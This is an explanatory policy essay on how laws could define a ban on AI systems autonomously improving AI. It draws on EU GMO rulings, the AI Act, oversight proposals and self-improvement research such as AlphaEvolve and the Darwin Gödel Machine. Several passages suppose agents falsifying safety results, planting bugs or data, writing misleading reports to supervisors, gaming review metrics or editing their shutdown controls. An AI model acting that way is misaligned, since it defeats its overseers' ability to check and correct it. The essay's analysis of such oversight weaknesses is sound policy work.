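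Advocate General Michal Bobek advised the Court on the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he thought that a generic category such as "mutagenesis" should include every technique that people understand to belong to it at the time of the case. The only limit was the one in the annex, on recombinant molecules. Words like "vehicle" also change what they refer to over the years, and Bobek called fixing their meaning "a singularly originalist approach to legal interpretation", Courthouse News reported.

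Bobek also raised practical objections to an exemption for techniques that were safe and in routine use in 2001. A court would have to decide how to treat a technique that only a few laboratories used in 2001, one that somebody modified slightly in 2005 using research from the 1980s, or one that everyone believed safe in 2001 but later found not to be. The same questions would arise under an exemption limited to "AutoML methods in customary use in 2026", and probably sooner, because AI methods change faster than plant-breeding methods.

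The Court disagreed with Bobek. On July 25, 2018, it held that the exemption covers only organisms produced by mutagenesis methods that have a range of conventional uses and a long safety record. It used the recital's reason for the exemption to limit what the term "mutagenesis" covered. The Court reasoned that exempting all mutagenesis would undermine both the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment and the precautionary principle behind it. It also noted that the new methods could produce modified varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those from random mutagenesis. Gene-edited plants therefore needed authorization, however small the edit.

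Many plant scientists were appalled. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that some called the ruling "catastrophic" and others "absurd". Professor Jansson, who had a gene-edited cabbage, photographed it before and after the judgment and remarked, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." He had a point, because the ruling made a plant's legal status depend on how it was produced, even when the plant itself gave no cause for concern. But Bobek's reading would have exempted a powerful new technology because of a word written into the law before the technology existed. The Court had to accept one of these errors, and it chose to regulate too much.

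### The second ruling and its test

The 2018 judgment left unclear how much an old technique could change before it counted as new. In 2020 the Conseil d'État concluded that the exemption no longer covered random mutagenesis *in vitro*, on plant cells from which breeders then grow whole plants, but only random mutagenesis *in vivo*, on whole plants or parts of them. The French authorities didn't implement this, partly because the Commission opposed treating the two differently. The associations went back to court to seek a penalty, and the case returned to Luxembourg as C-688/21.

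The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) summarizes the Court's answer of February 7, 2023. A method that changes genetic material by the same process as an established one, but has some other new feature, loses the exemption if that feature is likely to lead to modifications that differ, "by their nature or by the rate at which they occur", from the established method's results. Otherwise, it stays exempt. The Court did not count growing cells *in vitro* as a relevant difference, partly because the directive leaves unregulated other techniques that may involve *in vitro* cultures.

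The Court was trying to avoid two bad outcomes. If only the basic process mattered, breeders could produce quite different organisms "under cover of" a familiar technique. If every modification ended the exemption, it would soon cover almost nothing. In *Ad hoc expert opinion*, written for Germany's nature conservation agency, Spranger (2023) reads "under cover of" as a deliberate warning against evasion. The German version of the judgment uses *Deckmantel*, a word for a pretext. Spranger may be reading a little too much into the phrase, since a technique can change until its name no longer describes it without anyone intending that, but the Court's test works whether or not the change is intended.

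The ruling removed a threat to products the seed industry was already selling. In *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis* (2023), Euroseeds welcomed the clarity for varieties that had been on the EU market for years. Their status had been in doubt even though neither the plants nor the text of the exemption had changed.

The test transfers fairly well to hyperparameter tuning. A Bayesian search with a better statistical model would stay exempt, since it still returns a learning rate and a batch size. The agent in (E) would not, because a new learning algorithm is a different kind of result from a new value for an existing setting. A language model that proposes ordinary settings but finds good ones fifty times faster would be a harder case, because only the speed is new. A court would have to decide how large a speedup ends the exemption.

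The Court had two advantages that a court applying an AI ban might lack. First, the directive contained a reason for its exemption, even if people disputed how the two were connected, and a bare Schedule contains none. A drafter who wants courts to read "hyperparameter tuning" narrowly should therefore say why it is exempt. Second, the Court was interpreting a system of authorizations. A criminal court asked to imprison an engineer might well prefer Bobek's approach and give the term its current meaning, including any techniques that engineers have since come to call by that name.

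### From the technique to the result

The EU eventually changed the law. A 2021 Commission study concluded that the GMO rules were unfit for plants made with certain new techniques, and the Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023. Enforcement was one problem, because laboratories cannot always tell a gene edit from a natural mutation; the resulting DNA can be identical. A ban on AI improving AI would be similarly hard to enforce, since an inspector cannot tell from a finished model whether a person, a grid search or an agent chose its learning rate.

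The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis inserts genetic material that breeders could also have brought in by crossing. The regulation exempts plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding (category 1) from most GMO rules. All other plants made with these techniques (category 2) stay under those rules, with some adjustments.

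Numerical criteria determine whether a plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one. With targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, while a deletion can be any size. Any one protein-coding sequence may have at most three such changes, not counting changes in introns and regulatory sequences. Cisgenesis has separate conditions, mainly that the inserted material comes from the breeders' gene pool and doesn't interrupt the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.

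The total number of modifications may not exceed 20 per monoploid genome (a single set of chromosomes). A plant with two sets may therefore have up to 40, and bread wheat, which has six, may have up to 120. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance are never in category 1, however few changes they have.

These criteria will also become outdated as scientists learn more about what happens in nature. The regulation lets the Commission amend them, provided it publishes a report showing that the criteria no longer reflect natural or conventional variation.

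EU Transition Pathways' *European Parliament adopts new rules* describes the change as a move from judging the method to judging the plant's final genetic characteristics. That is mostly right, but eligibility for category 1 still depends on a list of techniques, since only plants from targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis can enter it. If a new technique makes exactly the same edit, the plant will have to follow the old rules until the legislature acts.

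According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the 2001 directive. By that date, almost ten years will have passed since the first ruling created the problem. AI laboratories change how they work within months, so a similar flaw in a ban on AI improving AI would need to be fixed much sooner.

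The plant criteria would be hard to copy in any case. Breeders know roughly what conventional breeding can produce, so "equivalent" has a meaning. A similar clause for AI would exempt any change engineers could have made by conventional means, and given enough time they could make almost any change. Counting modifications wouldn't help either, because an agent may affect the model much more by changing one line of the learning algorithm than by changing a thousand lines of data-loading code.

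### The AI Act's list of techniques

EU lawmakers also tried a technique list for AI itself. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies only to "AI systems", so the definition of that term determines who has obligations. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 combined a function with a list. As the Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) quotes it, an AI system was software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans, and whose developers used at least one of the "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". The annex had three entries:

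- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods

This list defined what the law would cover, so its default resembled that of a list of prohibited techniques. The law would not have applied to software built with an unlisted technique, whatever the software could do.

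Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might also leave loopholes for companies that wanted to avoid regulation. The breadth came mostly from the last entry, which included statistical approaches and search, and so covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line and a route planner. The Center for Data Innovation said it was difficult to cover both existing and new approaches in a field that keeps changing.

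The annex's first entry, however, would have aged well because it was so general. "Machine learning", with deep learning as an example, covers the language models that became famous after the proposal and the agents that laboratories have since built on them. Such generality is much less of a problem in a list of covered techniques than in a list of exemptions. A law that covers "machine learning" can still impose duties only on risky uses, whereas a ban that exempted it would exempt everything the ban was meant to stop.

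The member states' governments were the first to shorten the list. In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that dropped the statistical entry and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to Pingen (2023), *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Futurium's *Council of EU* attributes the change to a need for clear criteria to tell AI from simpler software. The Council's version also required "elements of autonomy", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), so a functional test was already partly replacing the annex's list.

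The final Act of 2024 defines an AI system without listing techniques. It describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The most important word is "infers". A recital explains that the definition should exclude systems based on rules that only people have defined. It also mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. These entries survive from the annex, but they now serve as examples for a definition based on what a system does.

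### The exclusions in the Commission's guidelines

A company could not tell from the functional definition whether its regression model or its old scheduling software was an AI system. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines, which it published in February 2025, just after the definition began to apply. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that the Commission had approved the guidelines but not formally adopted them. The Commission adopted them on July 29.

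The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. They warn against applying the definition mechanically and state that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is possible. They then describe four groups of systems that fall outside:

- systems that improve, speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimization, such as linear regression
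- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or calculating an average from a survey
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

A list was used again, this time as a set of exclusions from a functional definition. It is needed because most questions that reach a regulator concern familiar software, and the people asking want an answer they can look up.

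The exclusions also have problems. The guidelines treat use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. This resembles the long safety record in the mutagenesis cases. But while a long record with a breeding method is evidence about its risks, the age of a piece of software is weak evidence of whether it infers anything, since people have used neural networks for decades.

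The examples also conflict. The guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, but exclude the chess program, which works by search. They present learning from labeled data as a central AI technique, but exclude linear regression, which also does this. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complained that the examples of included and excluded systems followed no obvious logic. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objected to the exclusion of systems that technically use machine learning "due to its performance", meaning that a basic statistical rule would do as well.

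A ban on AI improving AI that borrowed the Act's definition would probably inherit these exclusions. The group on mathematical optimization includes systems that speed up optimization through "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". This closely describes the Bayesian search in (A), which learns an approximation of the loss and uses it to choose the next trial. The search would not count as an AI system, so tuning would be legal without an exemption in the ban.

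But training a model is also mathematical optimization, so a laboratory could argue that the agent in (E), which makes training faster, is a system for improving mathematical optimization. The argument should fail, because the guidelines introduce the excluded systems as having a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", and an agent that can rewrite a training program has far more capacity than that. Both systems fit the name of the group, and only the functional limit in the introductory sentence separates them.

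## Defining the ban by autonomy

The AI Act guidelines exclude systems with little capacity to adjust their output autonomously, and a ban on AI improving AI can also be based on autonomy. Under an autonomy test, the law would forbid improvements made without human approval or participation, but allow the same improvements if people were sufficiently involved. Because the test doesn't depend on a list of techniques, it would cover new methods as soon as they were used.

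A drafter who uses the word "autonomous" still has several choices to make. Requiring human approval is different from requiring human participation, since a manager can approve a plan without taking part in the work. Approval can apply to the goal, to each change or only to the finished model. It can also come before or after the work is done; ControlAI's draft bill for the UK would require it before each "material stage". The test for autonomy can apply to what an AI system does or to what it could do if allowed.

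### The red line of 2024

In 2024, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, proposed an autonomy test through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this "red line" as a ban on any AI improving itself or another AI without "explicit human approval and assistance".

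The "and" makes the rule stricter, because a person must both approve the work and assist with it. In activity (F), where a team of agents works for two weeks between reports, a person approves the project's continuation but doesn't obviously assist with it. The engineer in (A) does both by choosing the settings to tune, setting their ranges and picking the winning pair. Read this way, the red line allows the tuning run and forbids the team of agents, as most supporters of a ban would want. But it sets no minimum amount of assistance. An engineer who suggested one experiment every two weeks would have assisted the agents, so the laboratory could argue that (F) was legal too.

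A legislature also has to choose between "able" and "allowed", a choice that scientists issuing a warning can leave open. Clymer and colleagues write in one place that no system should be "able" to improve itself without approval, and in another that none should be "allowed" to. Today's coding agents are able to rewrite a training program with no help beyond the first instruction, so a laboratory might break the first version of the rule just by having such an agent. Under the second version, it could keep the agent as long as it withheld permission.

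### The workshop on minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues accepted the red line's aim but found that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They organized a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. Participants generally agreed on how autonomous AI research could become dangerous, on two thresholds, and on four safeguards that developers should have in place before crossing those thresholds. The workshop shows what a mixed group of experts will accept, though it can't test whether the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues come from Western institutions and Chinese ones such as Fudan and Tsinghua universities.

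AI development crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. The definition compares two losses. A laboratory is past the threshold if giving up its agents would cost it more productivity in software research than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If V is the laboratory's output, S its staff and A its agents, this comes down to

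$$V(S, 0) < V(S/2,\, A)$$

A laboratory that has reached this point would get more done with half its people and all its agents than with all its people and no agents. Some leading laboratories may have reached it, given how much of their code AI now writes. But no laboratory is likely to run the experiment, so any answer would be an estimate.

Under the recommendations for this threshold, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that the systems are safe. They should also have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

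The second threshold is about speed and danger. AI development crosses it if agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues explain each term:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year.
- Catastrophic capabilities are sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little" computing power is less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time, which is a generous allowance.
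- "Little" human help is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

Before that point, developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it would be unfair to criticize them as statutory language. Still, the last part of the second definition is useful to a drafter because it is based on how much human help the agents *need*, while the red line is based on how much they get. A laboratory can't reduce that need by adding a reviewer who signs forms, because the agents could do the same work without the reviewer. However, somebody has to find out what the agents could do alone, and letting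 them try isn't the safest way to do it.

The risks the workshop describes are also a reason to doubt approval as a safeguard. Agents with goals of their own might falsify the results of safety experiments, put bugs into code or plant dangerous material in training data. In (F), a person reads a report every two weeks and decides whether to continue, so if the agents wrote the report, the approval is only as reliable as they are.

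### The American bills

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would outlaw models that recursively self-improve or that alter their core goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until federal safeguards are in place and a new agency has approved the activity. Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC, but TNW, the news site that published Stan's article, had not seen the bill. Reporters were therefore working from a description of the ban, with no statutory definition or exemptions to examine.

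The description doesn't settle whether "on their own" applies to models that recursively self-improve, as it clearly does to models that change their objectives or controls. If it doesn't, the main ban has no autonomy test and also outlaws supervised loops. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) supports this broader reading, since it described a "temporary ban on recursive AI" without mentioning human involvement, but a journalist's wording is weak evidence of what a bill contains.

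The tuning run in (A) looks legal on either reading, because the search program improves another model, not itself. The word "self" therefore partly exempts such runs, but unfortunately it does the same for stronger methods. A laboratory could have model X improve model Y and then have Y improve X, and argue that neither ever improved itself.

The part of the bill about objectives and shutdown controls is easier to apply. An engineer can usually tell whether an agent has edited the code that switches it off, and an agent rarely has a good reason to do so without asking. An autonomy test works well there because the bill names a few things that a model must not change on its own. Improving AI is far broader, and much of it is harmless even when unsupervised.

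In Khanna's bill, approval also means a license from the agency to train or deploy a model. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory (one that develops the most advanced models) would report directly to the agency. An auditor has less reason than an employee to let a project proceed unchecked. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system.

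In California, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a package of bills on December 7, 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with stronger human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) calls the moratorium a pause on the "development" of recursive self-improvement technology, which it describes as AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". That is the newspaper's wording and may not be the bill's definition. On the same day, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would let the state limit AI-automated research when progress accelerates dangerously.

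If McNerney's bill does use a definition like the newspaper's, a companion measure, also McNerney's, could help laboratories escape it. That measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously, and a laboratory that complied could point to the evaluators as proof that its AI was never improving without human intervention. The drafters could prevent this by stating that watching a process doesn't count as intervening in it. As with ControlAI's draft, it's also unclear whether a pause on "development" would stop a laboratory from running an agent that it has already built.

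Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 would give California the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". This is close to Anthropic's definition, which the company says its models don't yet meet. A ban with this wording would therefore probably forbid nothing that Anthropic does today, and a laboratory could later avoid the ban by having a person contribute one suggestion to the design.

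The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal proposal, would only help the National Institute of Standards and Technology measure AI's ability to improve AI. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. An autonomy test would need such measurements too, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on autonomy without some way to tell how autonomous a project is.

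### How the test sorts the six activities

The ban's effect depends heavily on what people have to approve. The sample clause in the first section required a human to decide on each change. A looser clause would require a human only to approve the result before anyone uses it.

| Activity | A human must decide on each change | A human must approve the result |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Bayesian search | Illegal: the program chooses the trials | Legal: the engineer picks the best pair |
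| (B) Architecture search | Illegal: nobody looks at most of the designs | Legal if an engineer accepts the winner |
| (C) Model-written training data | Illegal: people read only a small sample | Legal: engineers decide to train on the data |
| (D) Coding assistant | Legal: the engineer checks every line | Legal |
| (E) Agent rewriting algorithms | Illegal: the agent keeps whatever raises the score | Legal if the person who sees the final version accepts it |
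| (F) Team of agents | Illegal: hundreds of changes between reports | Legal if the person who reads the reports accepts the new recipe |

The strict clause allows only the coding assistant, while the loose one can allow everything. A laboratory might argue that a trial in (A) isn't a "change", because the program discards most trials. But most experiments in (E) and (F) are discarded too, so accepting this argument would exempt the agents as well as the tuning run.

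A drafter would probably look for a rule in between, such as one that bars any AI system from improving AI for more than 14 days without human approval. Activity (F) complies because a person reviews the project every two weeks. But if the engineer in (A) plans a larger sweep, with 2,000 trials over three weeks, and lets the program start the full training run with the best values, the sweep becomes illegal on the fifteenth day because nobody makes a decision during those three weeks.

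This gets the two cases backwards. However long the sweep runs, it can only find a better learning rate and batch size, while the agents can rewrite the training recipe of a more capable model in an afternoon. The test fails because autonomy is about who makes the decisions, which has little to do with what those decisions can change.

Letting (F) through is a much worse mistake than banning the sweep if the law is meant to prevent a loop of increasingly capable AI researchers. The engineer can make the sweep legal by looking at a chart once a week and pressing "continue", which takes about a minute but does nothing for safety. And if pressing a button is enough for the sweep, the agents' supervisor will argue that it should be enough for the agents too.

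### Repairs and how nominal approval defeats them

Approval is nominal when the person giving it doesn't really scrutinize the work and has no real prospect of refusing. Even a reviewer acting in good faith may approve work this way under pressure to avoid delays. Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate most software research to agents, and a reviewer who delays that work for a week will have to explain why. A drafter can try to make approval more demanding in several ways.

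One way to measure autonomy is to count human decisions. For example, the law could require at least one for every 100 changes. The overnight run in (A) would pass, because it has 50 trials and two human decisions, one when the engineer sets it up and one in the morning. The agents in (F) would fail if they made 300 changes between reports. But the larger sweep, with 2,000 trials and one decision at the start, would fail by a wider margin. Any limit loose enough to allow that sweep would also allow the agents.

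A rule that counts approvals is also easy to get around. A supervisor who approves 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. If the law limits approvals per day, the agents can combine a hundred edits into one change for the supervisor to approve. The drafter would then need to define a single change, which is hard in software, where one line can matter more than a whole file.

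Limiting the time between reviews avoids that problem, since everybody agrees on how long a day is. However, agents can work in parallel. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours. A hundred agents could do that much work in eight hours, and 2,400 hours of work in a day, which is more than a full-time employee works in a year. A daily review would therefore cover more work each time the laboratory bought chips to run more agents, even if the law stayed the same.

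The law could instead limit agents' total working hours, but a faster model does more in an hour, and a large tuning sweep on hundreds of machines would use up the allowance quickly. Under either kind of limit, the laboratory could hold a two-minute meeting whenever a review is due. A time limit is still useful because it ensures that a person has a chance to stop the project, but it can't ensure that the person examines the work.

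Requiring the reviewer to understand the change is more promising, and close to what the workshop recommended for safety-critical details. Clymer and colleagues want developers to "fully understand" how they develop their models, not just know the facts. This requirement classifies (A) and (F) correctly, however long the sweep is. An engineer can grasp a new learning rate at a glance, but may need days to work through hundreds of changes to a training recipe.

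"Understand" needs a careful definition. Engineers often adopt a setting because it worked better in trials, without knowing why, so a law that required them to know why would forbid much ordinary research by people. The law could require only that a reviewer know what changed and what effects the tests showed, and a reviewer could meet that requirement by repeating a summary that an AI system wrote. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust it, but the reviewer may have no alternative if agents produce too much code too quickly for a person to check.

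An inspector could test whether a reviewer understands a change by asking them to predict its effect before they see the results. A correct prediction would be harder to fake than a signature. But good researchers are often wrong about which experiments will work, so a poor prediction wouldn't prove that the review was a formality.

McNerney has tried to require more than a signature before. His No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026, would bar employers from firing or disciplining a worker solely on the basis of an AI system's decision. If an automated system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to "review and corroborate" the decision, according to California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. "Corroborate" suggests finding independent support, which is more than reading the system's reasons and agreeing with them.

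For AI research, corroborating a change could mean having a person rerun the experiment and check the result. This would make nominal approval much harder, but it would be slow. If checking took four hours per change, the 300 changes in (F) would need 1,200 hours every two weeks, or 15 people working full time. Supporters of a ban might welcome this, since the loop could then go no faster than people could follow. A laboratory would object, with some justification, that the requirement amounted to a ban on automated research. It would also want to hand the checking to another AI system, so the law would have to specify whether a person who starts an automated check has corroborated the change.

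A regulator could also check how often supervisors reject changes. A supervisor who approved 5,000 changes in a row probably wasn't reading them, although the changes may all have been good. A laboratory that knew about this measure could game it by having its agents include a few obviously bad changes for the supervisor to reject.

### Why its defenders keep the test

Defenders of the autonomy test can reply that the law is supposed to protect human control, so a test for anything else would be a proxy. Becker, whose bill relies more on the pace of progress, gives the same reason, warning in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) of "explosive growth in capabilities that would blow through our ability to control it". McNerney said of the bill on firing workers that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to a press release from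 the California State Senate. If the aim is human control, a search that people can direct and stop is acceptable however open it is, and so is even a large gain in capability if people remain in charge of it.

They can also dispute the verdict on the long tuning sweep. A washing machine runs for two hours without a human decision, but nobody thinks its owner has lost control of it. The owner chose the program, knows roughly what will happen and can switch the machine off. The engineer is in the same position, so a test that rules out the sweep measures the wrong thing. On this view the law should require control, of which frequent decisions are only one sign. A person has control if they can foresee the range of possible results and can stop or reverse the process.

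That is a good answer for (A), and it gives a sensible reason to worry about (F), whose supervisor can stop the project but can't foresee what the agents will try. But whether a person can foresee the results depends mostly on how many kinds of change the system can make, so a defender who relies on foresight has added a second test to the first. The defender would do better to write that test into the law than to leave a court to infer it from the word "control".

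Even a nominal approval has some value to a prosecutor because it records who allowed the work to continue and when. People also tend to read more carefully if their own name is on the form. But a junior engineer could end up taking the blame for changes that nobody could have reviewed in the time available. A law that relied on signatures would at least have to hold the company responsible too and tell the engineer beforehand how much checking is enough, partly to provide fair notice under criminal law.

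Some supporters of a ban would reject the defenders' premise. They fear the speed of a self-improving loop even when people supervise it, because supervisors may approve each step for good reasons and still end up with a system they can't control. An autonomy test doesn't address that fear unless it requires review slow enough to hold back the loop. Drafters can make oversight harder to fake by wording the test better, but that won't settle whether a supervised loop is acceptable.

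## Defining the ban by how open the search is

If the worry is that people can't foresee what an automated system will come up with, a drafter can limit what the system is able to try and stop counting human decisions. A search test might read:

> An automated search for improvements to an AI system is lawful if it chooses only among options that people specified before the search began. It is unlawful if the system doing the search can write new algorithms.

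This clause correctly classifies the two cases that the autonomy test got wrong. The three-week sweep over learning rate and batch size is legal because people chose both settings and their ranges, no matter how long the engineer stays away. The team of agents in (F) can write any training code, so it is illegal even if a person reviews its work often. The clause also permits the architecture search in (B), because the program can't add a seventh block, but it bans the agent in (E) from rewriting a learning algorithm.

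### Counting the options

The obvious way to measure how open a search is would be to count the possible designs. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a benchmark for comparing methods of architecture search, uses a small network component in which six connections join four nodes. Each connection carries one of five operations, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible designs. That is few enough to train them all in advance, so other researchers don't have to repeat the training. *NATS-Bench* (2020) has a search space with the same number of designs and a second one for choosing how large the network should be.

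Programs are far more numerous. A program is a string of tokens, such as variable names and plus signs. If a menu offers k options at each of m positions, and a program has n tokens from a vocabulary of V, the counts are

$$N_{\text{menu}} = k^{m}, \qquad N_{\text{program}} = V^{n}$$

A language model could plausibly have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That gives 10²⁰ possible strings of four tokens, more than the 3.7 quadrillion networks in (B), and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 200 tokens, the length of a short function. Most of these strings aren't working programs, but many are.

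A cap on the number of options, say at a trillion trillion, wouldn't distinguish the two activities. Their formulas are the same apart from the letters, because writing a program is choosing from a menu of V tokens n times. Counting options also fails for ordinary tuning. There are infinitely many learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, and even a computer that stores numbers in the common 32-bit format can represent about 56 million of them.

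| What the search chooses | Number of options | What can differ between options |
|---|---|---|
| A design from the 15,625 in the benchmark | 15,625 | Which operation sits on which connection |
| One learning rate, in 32-bit numbers | About 56 million | The size of the training step |
| A program of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | Potentially the whole procedure |
| Twenty learning rates, one per layer | About 10¹⁵⁵ | The sizes of the training steps |

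By this measure, tuning twenty learning rates is a far more open search than writing a short program. The law should instead limit expressiveness, meaning how much the procedures that the options can describe differ from one another. A program can replace the update rule, whereas changing a learning rate only changes the rule's step size.

Expressiveness has no agreed unit, but computer science has one well-known threshold for it, Turing-completeness. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation that a computer could carry out, given enough time and memory. Most systems that matter for a ban, but not all, lie on one side or the other of that threshold.

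### From menus to programs

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, limited the search to options that people had set in advance. Their controller, a small neural network, designed image classifiers layer by layer. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of filters from four options each. Filters are the pattern detectors that the classifier slides across an image. The computer trained each design, measured its accuracy on held-out images and adjusted the controller to make good choices more likely. People also fixed the type of layer and the way each network learned.

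Even this menu, with 64 combinations per layer, allows about 10²⁷ networks of 15 layers, before counting the optional connections between layers. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that this took 800 graphics chips three to four weeks. After people added 40 filters to each layer of the best design, it misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of a similar kind. A separate search, over about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs for a language model's memory cell, lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 66.0 to a record 62.4.

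Zoph and Le also tried a larger set of options for the memory cell, adding one way to combine inputs and one mathematical function, but the results were only comparable to those from the smaller set. They called the choices their controller made "hyperparameters", so an exemption for hyperparameter tuning would arguably have covered the whole project.

Four years later, a team at Google removed most of the menu. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched over complete learning algorithms built from 65 high-school-level mathematical operations. The search began with empty programs. In each cycle it picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The team fixed how programs were scored and gave them a frame of three functions, which set up the memory,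 make a prediction and learn from the error.

Good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10¹² in such a space, even for a trivial task. The search nevertheless rediscovered neural networks and the standard method of training them. Its best algorithm distinguished between two classes of images correctly 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

AutoML-Zero's search was much more open than Zoph and Le's, but its result, a two-layer network, was much weaker by the standards of its day. It is also hard to classify under the sample clause because both sentences apply to it. People chose all 65 operations before the search began, but the system wrote new algorithms. Turing-completeness wouldn't clearly settle the matter either, because the programs had a small memory and no loops. They also couldn't represent convolution, the sliding of filters, which was built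 into Zoph and Le's menu.

Language models made searching among programs practical. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs and asks a language model to modify the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection and notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, the program that scores each candidate. The evaluator stays fixed, while the system can rewrite as much as an entire codebase.

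The gains were useful but fairly modest. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that code 23% faster and cut training time by 1% for the Gemini models, including those AlphaEvolve itself runs on. The system also sped up another standard component of language models by up to 32.5% and discovered a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Some later gains were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved its quality.

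In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches over its own code. It starts with one simple coding agent and an archive to hold that agent's descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the real software problems on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%, and its score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

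Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent writes in Python, which is Turing-complete, so it could in principle build any program. In this experiment, it could not change the underlying language model, how the archive was maintained or the rule for picking parents. The improvements were changes such as better editing tools. The team also envisioned agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left them for later because training is so expensive.

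Researchers have since made more of these fixed parts editable. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor in which the part that produces the modifications can itself be modified. In AIDE², from the startup Weco, one agent rewrote another's code for eight days without supervision. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports seven successive improved versions, with gains on tasks the system hadn't seen. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) adds that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years.

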